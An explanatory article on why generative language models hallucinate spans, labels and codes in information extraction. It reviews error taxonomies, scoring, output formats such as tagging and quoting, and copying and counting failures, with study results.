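# Why generative language models hallucinate and miss instructions in information extraction

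## How encoders and decoders extract information from text

Information extraction turns text such as news articles, clinical notes and contracts into structured records that a database can store. These records contain names, the facts that connect them and the values of certain fields. Two kinds of neural network now do most of this work. Encoder models score stretches of the input text and return the ones that score high. Decoder models, the kind behind ChatGPT and most other chatbots, write the answer as new text. This makes them flexible, since the user can ask for almost anything in plain words. But the writing process doesn't restrict the answer to what is in the input, so a decoder model can return a name that the input does not contain or a label that nobody asked for.

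### The tasks

Entity recognition (usually called "named entity recognition", or NER) finds the spans that name things and gives each one a type. A span is a contiguous stretch of the input with a fixed start and end. The sentence "Turing was born in London" contains two such spans, "Turing" (a person) and "London" (a location). The types come from a label set that the user chooses. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003) describes a widely used test with four types: persons, organizations, locations and miscellaneous. The miscellaneous type includes events such as "1000 Lakes Rally" and also adjectives such as "Italian", which few people would call a name unprompted. Most label sets have conventions like this that cannot be inferred from the labels alone.

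Relation extraction looks for facts that connect entities. Its output is a relation triple, made of a head entity, a relation label and a tail entity, such as (Turing, born in, London). The order matters, because swapping the two names makes the triple wrong. *Large language models for generative information extraction*, a survey by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024), distinguishes three versions of the task, which get progressively harder. In relation classification, the system already has the two entities and only picks the label. In "relation triplet" extraction, it must also find the two entity spans, and in "relation strict" extraction, it must also give each entity the right type.

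Schema-based extraction covers both tasks and lets the user specify the whole output in a schema: the fields, their types, how they nest and which labels the model may use. A schema for biographies might ask for a name, a place of birth and a year of birth. For the Turing sentence, the correct record fills the first two fields and leaves the third empty because the sentence gives no year. *Unified Structure Generation for Universal Information Extraction* (Lu, Liu et al., 2022) reduced all such tasks to two operations. Spotting finds a span of a given kind, and associating links one span to another under a named role. In the paper's notation, the example becomes ((person: Turing (born in: London)) (location: London)). The same notation handles events, another common target, where a system has to find the word that signals the event ("born") and the people, places and times that belong to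 it.

### Scoring the input or writing a string

Encoders and decoders both first split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT, the best-known encoder model, has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The same text can often be split in more than one way. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) gives an example in which the input "Hello." is split into "Hello" and ".", but the model may generate the same characters as "Hel", "lo" and ".".

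For every token, the network keeps a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, and recomputes it layer by layer. A step called attention mixes into each token's vector some of the content of other tokens' vectors, giving more weight to those that seem relevant. In an encoder model, each token can draw on the tokens to its left and right. "Turing" is also the name of a programming language, but the word "born", two places to the right, shows that this Turing is a person, and an encoder can add that information to the vector for "Turing". In a decoder model, each token draws only on itself and the tokens to its left, so the vector for "Turing", the first word, never receives anything from "born". The model can still use that information in its answer, because it starts answering only after the whole sentence and each token of the answer can draw on all of it. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang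 and colleagues, 2018) explains that the left-only network is called a "decoder" because it can generate text.

To extract entities with an encoder, developers add a small layer that scores each token's vector against each label. For the Turing sentence the output is B-PER, O, O, O, B-LOC, where B marks the beginning of an entity and O a word outside any entity. "Alan Turing" would get B-PER and I-PER, with I for "inside". Where a word splits into several tokens, Devlin and colleagues scored only the first. Other encoders score whole spans against each label. Five words contain fifteen possible spans, so with two labels the model computes thirty scores. *GLiNER* (Zaratiana, Tomeh and colleagues, 2023) presents an encoder of this kind that takes the label names as text alongside the sentence, so users can change the label set without retraining. Both designs output only positions in the input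 and entries in the label set, so they can still make errors but cannot produce a name that is absent from the text.

A decoder model works differently. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats. Xu and colleagues write the probability of an answer Y of m tokens, given the text X and the instructions P, as a product:

p(Y | X, P) = p(y₁ | X, P) × p(y₂ | X, P, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | X, P, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

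Each factor depends on everything the model has already written, mistakes included. And no factor restricts the next token to words that occur in X, or to labels that occur in P. The text and the instructions only shift the probabilities. If the instructions ask for a JSON list (JSON is a standard format for structured data), a good answer looks like this:

```
[{"type": "PER", "text": "Turing"}, {"type": "LOC", "text": "London"}]
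```

This output is still only a string, so an ordinary program has to parse it as JSON, check that PER and LOC are in the label set, and search the sentence for "Turing" and "London" to recover their positions, characters 1 to 6 and 20 to 25. The string may not parse, a label may be unknown, or the search may find no match or several. A simple search can be enough when the model copies the text accurately. Lu and colleagues, working with fine-tuned models, took the first match that an earlier answer had not already used, and put the resulting error below 0.5%. Semin and colleagues found that developers also use other output formats, such as a full copy of the sentence with tags around the entities, or a list of numerical positions.

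### Exact match and F1

Researchers compare a system's output with human annotations. An entity usually counts as correct only if its start, end and type all match the annotation. Precision is the share of predicted entities that are correct, and recall is the share of annotated entities that the system finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low.

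Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder introduce the task with the sentence "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", which contains three entities. Suppose a model returns four: "U.N." as an organization, "Baghdad" as a location, "official Ekeus" as a person and "heads" as a miscellaneous name. The first two are correct, so precision is 2/4, or 0.50, and recall is 2/3, or 0.67. This gives an F1 of 0.57, which papers often multiply by 100 and report as 57.

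The near miss on Ekeus counts as two errors here, a wrong prediction and a missed entity. An invented name in its place would have counted the same, so an F1 score alone doesn't measure how much a model hallucinates. Measuring that requires sorting the errors by kind. Some researchers score less strictly. Semin and colleagues, for example, give credit by the character, so "official Ekeus" earns five characters out of fourteen.

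The rule for scoring relations varies, and Lu and colleagues used two. Under the triplet rule, a prediction is correct if the relation label and both entity strings are right. The strict rule also requires the right positions and entity types. If a system outputs (Turing, born in, London) but classifies Turing as an organization, the prediction is correct under the triplet rule but wrong under the strict rule, so triplet and strict scores should not be compared directly.

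### Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned

The number of examples a model gets from a dataset before being tested on it matters at least as much as the scoring method. In a zero-shot test, the model gets only instructions and no examples from the dataset. A few-shot test adds a handful of labelled examples, either in the prompt or as a tiny training set. Lu and colleagues tried one, five and ten sentences per type. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the dataset's full training portion, which has more than 14,000 sentences in the English part of CoNLL-2003.

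A model can count as zero-shot on a dataset even if it was trained for extraction on other data. Zaratiana and colleagues trained GLiNER on 44,889 passages in which ChatGPT had marked about 240,000 entity spans of 13,000 types. GLiNER still counts as zero-shot on CoNLL-2003 because none of those examples came from that dataset.

Zero-shot scores for chat models also vary considerably between teams. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Information Extraction Capabilities* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reports an F1 of 67.2 for ChatGPT on CoNLL-2003, while Zaratiana and colleagues reprint a score of 52.5 from another team, which used different prompts. Fine-tuned BERT scores about 92.8 on the same data. Its lead over ChatGPT does not measure the difference between encoders and decoders, because BERT was trained extensively on examples that follow the dataset's conventions, while ChatGPT was given only a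 few lines of instructions.

### A short history

For several years after BERT appeared in 2018, the standard method was to fine-tune an encoder as a tagger, with a separate model for each label set. In 2022, Lu and colleagues replaced these models with UIE, a single network that took the schema as part of its prompt. Its encoder read the input, and its decoder generated the extracted structure as a new string. ChatGPT then raised the hope that extraction would need no training. In February 2023, Wei, Cui and colleagues recast extraction as a series of questions to ChatGPT in *ChatIE*, and reported that this beat some fully trained models on several datasets. Two months later, Li and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 14 datasets and got much worse results in most tasks when it had to choose from a given label set. They suspected that earlier studies had used test samples too small to trust. Human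 judges found ChatGPT's answers surprisingly good when it had no label set, an early hint that the problem was partly in keeping to given categories.

Later in 2023, developers trained the generative models InstructUIE, GoLLIE and UniversalNER specifically to follow extraction instructions. Around the same time, GLiNER gave users the same freedom to choose labels with a small encoder. Researchers are still pursuing both approaches. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, fine-tuned eight open decoder models and found them competitive with encoder taggers on general text but weaker on biomedical text.

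### What counts as a hallucination

Extraction needs a different definition of hallucination from the everyday one, which is a chatbot stating something false. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a 2020 paper by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, defines a hallucination as a span of the summary that the input document does not support, whether or not it is true. One of the models in the paper summarized an article about the London mayoral election and added the year, 2016. The year was right, but the article did not give it, so the paper calls it a factual hallucination. The paper treats true additions like this as acceptable in a summary, but notes that the field had no consensus on this.

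Extraction leaves much less room for that tolerance. Turing's year of birth was very probably in a large language model's training data, so the model may well enter 1912 in the year-of-birth field of the earlier schema. The year is correct, but the extraction is wrong because the sentence gives no year. Someone who runs the same schema over ten thousand documents cannot tell which years came from the documents and which came from training, and the years from training will be less accurate for obscure people.

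In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formally define the two standards for question answering. Under the faithfulness standard, an answer is a hallucination if the reference text fails to support any one of its claims. Under the factual standard, it is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific claim that is false. Both standards accept plain right answers and reject false additions, but only the faithfulness standard rejects true additions that the text doesn't support, such as 1912. The choice of standard therefore affects how many answers are counted as hallucinations. When Valjakka and colleagues had language models grade 900 answers, most of the models agreed more closely with human judgments of factual correctness once the prompt stopped asking for faithfulness. However, they accept faithfulness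 as the usual target for tasks based on a given text, and extraction is such a task.

The label set is a second limit. If the user allows only PER and LOC and the model labels London as CITY, the label is accurate but unusable. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) classifies conflict with the input instructions as a faithfulness hallucination, and a label from outside the set fits that description.

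A program can catch both the missing name and the unknown label by looking them up, but it cannot catch every claim that the text fails to support. If "lived in" were added to the allowed relations, a model might return (Turing, lived in, London). Both names occur in the sentence, the relation is allowed and the claim is true, but the sentence states only that Turing was born in London. A reader has to compare the triple with its source to notice the error, and then decide how to classify it. *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (2026) audited GPT-5's relation triples and classified elements as "hallucinated" only if they had no basis in the cited passage. It had separate categories for elements that came from the passage but were distorted or over-general. Among triples from failed fact checks, 4.2% of the elements were hallucinated and 15.6% were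 distorted or over-general.

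## What the errors are and how often each occurs

*Empirical Study of Zero-Shot NER with ChatGPT* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) sorted entity recognition errors into eight types, and later studies have reused this scheme. Zhan and colleagues illustrate it with the sentence: "Inter will be without suspended French defender Joceyln Angloma." In the correct answer, "Inter", the Milan football club, is an organization (ORG), "French" is miscellaneous (MISC) and "Joceyln Angloma" is a person (PER).

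| Error | Example | Name in the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented label | "Joceyln Angloma" as PLAYER | OOD type |
| Wrong type | "Inter" as a location | Wrong type |
| Boundary error, span too long | "defender Joceyln Angloma" as PER | Contain gold |
| Boundary error, span too short | "Angloma" as PER | Contained by gold |
| Boundary error, partial overlap | "defender Joceyln" as PER | Overlap with gold |
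| Over-extraction | "suspended" as MISC | Completely-O |
| Invented span | "Milan" as ORG | OOD mention |
| Omission | "French" missing from the answer | Omitted mention |

A simple lookup can catch invented labels and invented spans, but the other six errors are defined only by comparison with what the annotators marked, and annotators miss things too. Xie and colleagues suspect that some of the over-extractions they counted were real entities the annotators had overlooked.

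A span counts as invented if it does not appear verbatim in the input text. The footballer's first name is really spelled "Jocelyn", so a model that corrected the typo would have returned an invented span, just like a model that added "Milan".

The errors also affect F1 differently. A wrong type or a boundary error lowers both precision and recall, as the near miss on Ekeus did. Over-extractions and invented spans lower only precision, and omissions lower only recall.

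### Prompted models

Xie and colleagues first applied the scheme to zero-shot ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, mid-2023), using Chinese texts from the OntoNotes 4 dataset with four entity types. ChatGPT made 585 errors. Of these, 334 (57%) were over-extractions and 141 (24%) were wrong types. For example, in a sentence about an athlete who had won a silver medal, it labelled "silver medal" as a location. Another 79 errors (14%) were boundary errors and 23 (4%) were omissions. Only 4 were invented labels and 3 were invented spans, together about 1% of the total.

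These percentages are shares of the errors, not error rates, so the share of inventions can be tiny either because inventions are rare or because other errors are common. Xie and colleagues also tested ChatGPT on technical reports from nuclear power plants, where it made 800 errors on text with only 540 annotated entities. Fourteen of those errors were invented spans. Its F1 of 27.9 implies that it returned roughly 940 entities, so about 1.5% of its answers were not in the text. Nearly half of its answers were over-extractions.

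The number of invented spans depended heavily on the prompt. When Xie and colleagues asked about one entity type at a time, total errors on OntoNotes 4 fell from 585 to 530, but invented spans rose from 3 to 36. Asking which people a text mentions may lead a model to name one even when there are none, although the prompt allowed an empty list. They then also gave ChatGPT grammatical information about the sentence, sampled several answers, and kept an entity only if more than half of the answers included it. Invented spans fell to 10 and over-extractions to 176, while omissions rose to 43.

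*A Cooperative Multi-Agent Framework for Zero-Shot Named Entity Recognition* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different mix of errors with a later version of GPT-3.5. The system splits the work among four prompted "agents", one of which rates how helpful each example is. Of its 519 errors, 303 were omissions and 72 were partial overlaps, together 72%. None were invented spans or labels. It is unclear which dataset these errors come from, because the paper's text names WNUT-17 (noisy user-generated text) but the captions name GENIA (biomedical abstracts).

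Their system also uses majority voting, which tends to increase omissions. Voting can't fully explain them, though, because omissions were also the largest group of errors for all three older methods in the comparison. The choice of text probably matters more. One of the older methods, ChatIE, a question-and-answer method that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023, also produced 91 invented labels among its 910 errors, while no other method produced more than two. ChatIE first asks the model which entity types are present, which may lead the model to invent its own.

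The mix of errors in newer models also varies with the prompt and the dataset. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) prompted two large open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B, to annotate four datasets. On a subset of CoNLL-2003, false positives made up 43% of gpt-oss-120b's errors with a basic prompt and 16% with a schema prompt. On BC5CDR, a biomedical dataset, missing entities made up between 49% and 63% of errors. Wrong types made up less than 1%, because the dataset has only two types, chemicals and diseases, and a model has little opportunity to confuse them.

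Merdjanovska and colleagues call every false positive "hallucinated", even if its words occur in the text. One of their prompts produced 64% "hallucinated" errors on Wikigold, a set of Wikipedia articles. That figure is not comparable to the 3 invented spans that Xie and colleagues counted.

### A fine-tuned decoder and a fine-tuned encoder

Zhan and colleagues used the eight types to classify the errors of two models they had fine-tuned on CoNLL-2003. LLaMA3.1-8B, a decoder model, rewrote each sentence with brackets around the entities. BERT-MRC, an encoder model, treated each entity type as a question and marked where the answers started and ended in the text. The first two columns of figures below give each error type's share of the model's errors. The last two are estimates of how many such errors each model makes per 1,000 annotated entities, calculated from the shares and the F1 scores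 (93.85 for LLaMA and 93.04 for BERT-MRC).

| Error | LLaMA3.1-8B, share | BERT-MRC, share | LLaMA3.1-8B, per 1,000 | BERT-MRC, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong type | 38.2% | 29.0% | 29 | 28 |
| Over-extraction | 25.2% | 11.1% | 19 | 11 |
| Boundary errors | 22.9% | 14.4% | 18 | 14 |
| Omission | 13.7% | 45.5% | 11 | 43 |
| Invented span or label | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The estimated rates of wrong types are almost equal. Wrong types make up a larger share of LLaMA's errors mainly because it makes so few omissions. The difference in over-extraction is smaller as a rate than as a share, but it doesn't disappear.

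The estimates for BERT-MRC are less certain than those for LLaMA. A model with four times as many omissions as over-extractions should have higher precision than recall, but Zhan and colleagues list a precision of 92.33 and a recall of 94.61. Perhaps they copied these scores from the original BERT-MRC paper and counted the errors in their own run. LLaMA's listed precision and recall fit its error shares well.

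Most of the examples Zhan and colleagues give are borderline. BERT-MRC missed "Marcello Cuttitta" in "Italy recalled Marcello Cuttitta." In a report on Permian cash prices, LLaMA labelled "Permian" as a location, but the annotators had labelled it as miscellaneous. Zhan and colleagues blame such errors on a conflict between what the model learned in pre-training and the dataset's guidelines. LLaMA also labelled "Super 12" as miscellaneous, which counts as an over-extraction because the annotators left it unlabelled. But the Super 12 was a rugby competition, and the miscellaneous type includes events, so the model may have been right.

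BERT-MRC invented no spans because its design makes that impossible. LLaMA can invent spans, but in 3,453 test sentences every entity it wrote appeared in the input and every label it used came from the allowed set.

### Invented spans without fine-tuning

LLaMA3.1-8B invents spans when it is only prompted. *SEER* (2025), a benchmark in which models have to find the stretches of a text that express emotion, measures the share of predicted spans that do not occur in the text, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. With a basic prompt, this rate was 15.2% for LLaMA3.1-8B, 16.3% for Phi4-mini and 12.3% for the smaller LLaMA3.2-3B. Qwen models had the lowest rates. Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference, but with a prompt style called "Highlight", every model tested stayed at or below 5%.

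Fine-tuning is probably only part of the reason Zhan and colleagues found no invented spans. Their model also copied out the whole sentence, and its targets were names. Evidence of emotion is more likely to be a phrase or a clause, and a longer quotation gives the model more chances to change a word.

The way researchers match spans to the text also affects the rate. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) used a similarity score instead of an exact match to check the passages that Gemini 2.5 Pro quoted as evidence for relation triples. At a threshold of 80% similarity, 7.74% of the passages counted as hallucinations. Excluding passages on tables and figures reduced the rate to 1.44%, and lowering the threshold to 70% reduced it further to 0.63%. A program converted the reference text from PDF files, so some of the mismatches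 around tables may be conversion errors rather than model errors.

Some studies use a broader definition of hallucination. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) examined 264 legal citations that a language model extracted from 50 court judgments and counted 31 (11.7%) as hallucinated. Twenty of the 31 were among the 29 citations extracted as legal principles. The rate for the other categories combined was 4.7%. Of the 20, 12 were concepts that appear in the judgment but aren't legal principles, which makes them over-extractions in the scheme of Xie and colleagues. The other 8 were real legal principles that the judgment never cites.

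### Label sets too large to list

Most of the entity recognition tests above used between two and eighteen types, few enough to list in the prompt. But SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary used in medical coding, has numeric codes for hundreds of thousands of clinical concepts. A model that has to attach these codes to a clinical note must recall them from training or get them from another source.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this task using hospital discharge summaries. The study counted a code as hallucinated, or an invented label in the taxonomy above, if it did not exist in the March 2025 US release of SNOMED CT. A real code attached to the wrong phrase counted as an ordinary error.

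They ran each model in four settings. In the first, the model had to find the medical terms, give their character positions and supply the codes. In the second, it quoted each term and said which occurrence it meant, so it didn't need to count characters. In the third, it received the correct spans and supplied only the codes. In the fourth, it found the terms itself, a search program retrieved five candidate codes for each, and the model picked one. Each cell gives the percentage of all codes in the output that do not exist, then the same percentage with each distinct code counted once.

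| Model | Terms, positions and codes | Terms and codes | Codes for given spans | Choice from five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2 / 19.5 | 13.6 / 28.3 | 14.3 / 38.2 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6 / 42.2 | 10.9 / 24.9 | 13.6 / 34.5 | 0.003 / 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.8 / 55.0 | 17.8 / 34.5 | 19.3 / 52.5 | 0.003 / 0.02 |

The paper's headline range of 20–55% is the share of distinct codes that do not exist. Of all the entries in the output of the first three settings, counting repeats, 11–19% are non-existent codes. This share is much lower because most invented codes appear only once or a few times, so they make up less of the full output than of a list of distinct codes.

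All three models invented a larger share of their codes when given the correct spans than they did in the second setting. This is probably because a model that finds its own terms can skip those it has no code for, whereas the prompt with given spans required a code for every term. The models invented codes most often for blood test abbreviations, such as MCH and RDW. For another of these, MCV, GPT-5.2 sometimes returned 787-2, which is the right code in a different vocabulary, LOINC. This is the same kind of error as labelling London as CITY when only PER and LOC are allowed.

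Most of the invented codes would be easy to catch, because the last digit of a SNOMED code is a checksum calculated from the other digits, and the models usually got it wrong. According to the paper's tables, at least 96% of the distinct invented codes broke a formatting rule of this kind, although the figure in its conclusion is about a third. Retired codes, which are harder to spot, made up another 3–5% of the distinct codes in the first three settings. Born and colleagues did not count them as hallucinations because they are still listed in the release.

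When the models had five candidate codes to choose from, they almost never invented one. Each Claude model did so once, and GPT-5.2 never did. So whether a model invents labels seems to depend largely on whether it can see the permitted ones. ChatGPT in 2023 was much weaker than any of these three models, but with four types listed in its prompt, only 4 of its 585 errors were invented labels. The size of the label set may not be the only cause, because SNOMED codes are also long strings of digits with no visible meaning, which are harder to recall than a word like "person". Born and colleagues did not test a fine-tuned decoder model, so their results don't show whether training would remove these errors as it seems to for spans. *MTDiag* (2026), a project to build a dataset for medical diagnosis, reports a similar problem with MedGemma, a model specialized in medicine. MedGemma made up codes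 for UMLS, another large medical vocabulary, and the team gave up on using it for this purpose.

Three task-specific systems in the comparison invented no codes, because they can only output codes from an existing vocabulary. One of them, entity-paradigm, is a product of Emtelligent, where the researchers work, and a commercial Emtelligent engine annotated much of the test data. The researchers acknowledge that this biases the accuracy scores in their favour. It does not affect the counts of invented codes, because anyone can check a code against the official release.

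A system can avoid inventing codes and still be inaccurate. Amazon's Comprehend Medical invented none but had an F1 of 22, even though Born and colleagues gave it credit if any of its top five answers was right. KIRI, an open-source dictionary-based system, reached 78. For Claude Opus 4.6, the step that added candidates removed the invented codes but also reduced F1 from 61 to 23. When Opus received the correct spans and had to recall the codes, 45% of its codes were right, 14% did not exist, and 41% were real codes for the wrong concept. A lookup in the official release would not catch that last group.

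## Copying a span and saying where it is

An encoder labels particular words of the input, so each label already has a position. A decoder's output isn't tied to positions in this way, so the decoder has to describe the span in writing, and a program then has to work out which characters the description refers to.

### Tags, positions and quotes

Semin and colleagues reviewed how developers deal with this and found three basic methods, which they call tagging, indexing and matching. Matching means quoting the span, so "quoting" is the plainer name for it. For the sentence "Turing was born in London." the outputs look like this:

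```
Tagging:   <entity type="PER">Turing</entity> was born in <entity type="LOC">London</entity>.

Indexing:  [1:7] = PER
           [20:26] = LOC

Quoting:   [{"type": "PER", "text": "Turing"}, {"type": "LOC", "text": "London"}]
```

In tagging, the model copies the whole sentence with tags around the entities, and a program gets the positions by removing the tags and counting. In indexing, the model gives the positions of the span's first character and of the character just after the span. Quoting is the JSON format from earlier, where a program searches the input for each copied span.

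Obeidat, Al Nahian and Kavuluru (2025), in *Do LLMs Surpass Encoders for Biomedical NER?*, fine-tuned Mistral and Llama models to write every word followed by the tag an encoder would give it, as in "CD28:B-protein surface:I-protein receptor:I-protein". This keeps the position of every mention. Other developers ask for only the tags, which makes the output shorter, but the model must keep track of which word it has reached. Others number the input words so that the model can refer to them by number.

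The methods differ a lot in cost. For a text of n characters with m spans of average length l, Semin and colleagues estimate the length of the output in characters as:

- tagging: n + 28m
- indexing: 17m
- quoting: 13 + m(29 + l)

The constants count the tags, brackets and field names in their formats. For the Turing sentence, the formulas give 82 characters for tagging, 34 for indexing and 83 for quoting, so tagging is about as long as quoting. But the learners' essays in their data average 867 characters and 14 marked errors, and for an essay like that, tagging takes about 1,260 characters, quoting 480 and indexing 240. A decoder runs the whole network once for each token it writes, so longer outputs take longer. Obeidat and colleagues found that their decoders took ten to a hundred times as long as encoders, partly because the decoders were about twenty times larger.

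### Which format works best

Semin and colleagues compared the methods by prompting four open models, without fine-tuning them, on four tasks: entity recognition in 13 languages, finding grammatical errors in learners' English, finding errors in machine translations, and a synthetic pattern search. In the pattern search, the model gets about 100 random words and has to find, for example, every two-word sequence ending in "dry" that does not follow "house". The same words can occur several times, and only some occurrences count.

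The table shows F1 scores for Llama-3.3-70B and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, averaged over five runs. Predictions get partial credit for overlapping characters, but only if the label is right. "Numbered input" means the researchers put the character position in front of each word. LogitMatch, their own method, restricts quoting so that the model can only copy spans that appear in the input.

| Output format | Llama, entities | Llama, pattern | Qwen, entities | Qwen, grammar | Qwen, pattern |
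|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 82.8 | 79.5 | 73.3 | 27.2 | 40.2 |
| Character positions | 27.7 | 36.6 | 19.1 | 10.4 | 34.1 |
| Character positions, numbered input | 70.0 | 84.4 | 33.7 | 11.0 | 45.4 |
| Quoting | 81.7 | 48.5 | 74.1 | 12.1 | 42.8 |
| Quoting with occurrence number | 81.6 | 86.5 | 73.0 | 15.4 | 70.1 |
| LogitMatch | 79.8 | 47.4 | 73.3 | 17.4 | 40.1 |
| LogitMatch with occurrence number | 79.1 | 86.3 | 72.4 | 21.3 | 68.6 |

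Tagging and quoting scored nearly the same on entity recognition, and bare character positions scored far lower. Tagging did clearly better than the other formats on grammatical errors. These errors average only four characters, so a quote such as "the" often matches several places in the text. A missing word has no characters to quote, so the prompt asked the models to quote the word before the gap. The format hardly mattered on translation errors, because the models were poor at the task itself. Qwen3-8B scored between 7.5 and 11.9 with every format.

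Fine-tuning makes less difference than one might expect. Zhan and colleagues trained eight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on each of five output formats. Two of their datasets had flat entities and two had nested entities, where one entity can contain another. In a sentence from the biomedical dataset GENIA, "myeloid PU.1 binding site" is a piece of DNA, and the "PU.1" inside it is a protein. The same protein also appears earlier in the sentence. The last two columns give the average F1 of the eight models.

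| Format | Part of the output for this sentence | Flat | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inline brackets | `[myeloid [PU.1 PROTEIN] binding site DNA]` | 91.91 | 82.85 |
| Inline XML | `<DNA>myeloid <PROTEIN>PU.1</PROTEIN> binding site</DNA>` | 91.71 | 82.67 |
| JSON grouped by type | `"PROTEIN": ["PU.1", "PU.1"]` | 90.78 | 81.69 |
| JSON with occurrence number | `{"text": "PU.1", "label": "PROTEIN", "occurrence_index": 2}` | 91.17 | 80.07 |
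| JSON with character offsets | `{"text": "PU.1", "label": "PROTEIN", "start": 81, "end": 85}` | 53.91 | 34.53 |

Both inline formats are forms of tagging, and the difference between their scores is too small to mean much, since Zhan and colleagues ran each model only once. The flat scores of the first four formats are within about one point of each other, so a developer who can fine-tune would lose little by choosing a shorter one. The exception is the character-offset format, which scored lower even after training on as many as 60,000 sentences. The models wrote the quoted text in that format too, so the drop presumably comes from the numbers. A program that ignored the numbers and searched for the text would probably have recovered most of the loss.

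### Why models copy inaccurately

Tagging and quoting both depend on exact copying. The entity recognition data of Semin and colleagues separates punctuation from words, so one French place name appears as "Saint - Gaudens". Llama-3.3-70B removed the spaces when it quoted this name and "Haute - Garonne". It labelled both places correctly, but an exact search for either quote finds nothing, so a strict evaluation would count both as invented. Language models also correct typos, change capital letters and occasionally replace a false statement with a true one, because their training rewards likely text and the corrected version is usually more likely.

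Telling the model to copy text exactly helps somewhat. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tested models that transcribe images of documents, some with scrambled or misspelled words. An instruction to transcribe everything exactly cut the extra errors on scrambled words from 2.04% to 1.07% of words for Qwen3-VL-4B, and from 1.48% to 1.04% for Qwen3.5-4B. It also increased errors on undamaged documents, from 0.29% to 0.66% for Qwen3-VL-4B.

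Failure rates can be much higher when the quotes are longer. Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025), in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, gave people and models 186 pairs of a Czech or Slovak claim and a text that supports it. The people highlighted the supporting passages with a mouse, so they could not get the wording wrong. The models had to write the passages out and were told to copy the text verbatim. Mixtral 8x7B gave invalid output for 61.8% of the pairs. Larger models tended to do better, and Qwen2.5-72B did best, but size did not reliably predict the failure rate. Llama-3.1-8B failed about as often as the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, and gpt-oss-120b did unexpectedly badly.

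Models also miscopy strings that contain nothing to correct, so correction can't be the whole explanation. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on repeating long strings made up of two symbols, and on turning lists of 200 to 500 simulated measurements into Python lists. All three models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, and their accuracy often fell well below 50% on the longer ones.

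Wen and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could copy. It could copy by position, looking up the tenth token of the original to write the tenth token of the copy. Or it could copy by context, searching the input for the last few tokens it wrote and writing whatever follows them there. Context is enough for the Turing sentence, because "born in" occurs only once and is followed by "London". If the input also says that someone else was "born in Paris", the same lookup gives two possible continuations.

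Their explanation is that models mix the two methods. Most language models encode the distance between tokens, and the distance from a token to its copy depends on the length of the input, which makes lookup by position hard to learn. The results fit this explanation. In a separate test, they built strings of 1,000 symbols by repeating a short block and then changing some symbols at random. The more of the blocks they left intact, the worse all three models copied the string. In a small model they trained, attention also went to the right token and, at regular intervals, to wrong ones nearby. For the commercial models, their only evidence is the models' behaviour.

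Ordinary prose is far less repetitive than these strings, so this problem probably explains few of the errors in copying names. It matters more for tables, logs and lists of readings. It could also matter for a contract that mentions both "Northern Trading Limited" and "Northern Trading Holdings", where the first two words don't determine the third.

The risk of a copying error also grows with length. If a model copies each word correctly with probability q, and the errors are independent, it copies N words without an error with probability qᴺ. At 99.9% per word, a two-word name comes out right 99.8% of the time and a 150-word text only 86% of the time. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, found a much steeper decline when they had 11 open models copy 28-digit numbers into program code. With 100 numbers, 909 of 2,200 runs were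 complete, and gpt-oss-120b got every run right. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of 4,400 runs was complete. Limits on output length may explain some of this decline, since even the best runs with 500 numbers ended up with only about 270 of them.

Tagging needs a copy of the whole text, and a longer copy carries more risk of error. But an altered word matters only if it affects an entity or changes the count used to locate spans. To allow for such errors, Semin and colleagues' program estimates each span's position from the tagged copy and, if the text there doesn't match, uses the nearest match. This probably helps explain why tagging did well in their tests despite the extra copying.

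### Why models lose count

Giving a span's position avoids copying but requires counting characters, and a decoder processes text as tokens rather than characters. "London" may be a single token, with nothing in it to show that the word has six letters. Models learn token lengths only indirectly, so a position deep in a text is partly a guess. In one Czech translation, Gemma-4-31B marked characters 247 to 261 as an error, a span that starts in the middle of "letadla" and ends after the first letter of "letět". When positions were written in front of the words, the span it marked started and ended at word boundaries.

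Writing the positions into the input raised Llama-3.3-70B's entity recognition score from 27.7 to 70.0 and GPT-5-mini's from 38.3 to 78.9. Qwen3-8B's score rose only from 19.1 to 33.7. Semin and colleagues suggest that the inserted numbers make the text harder for the model to process, which would affect weaker models most. Letting Qwen3-8B reason before answering raised its score to 69.8 without any numbers in the input. While reasoning, it sometimes listed the characters one by one, and on some inputs the list was so long that the model hit the 16,384-token limit before answering.

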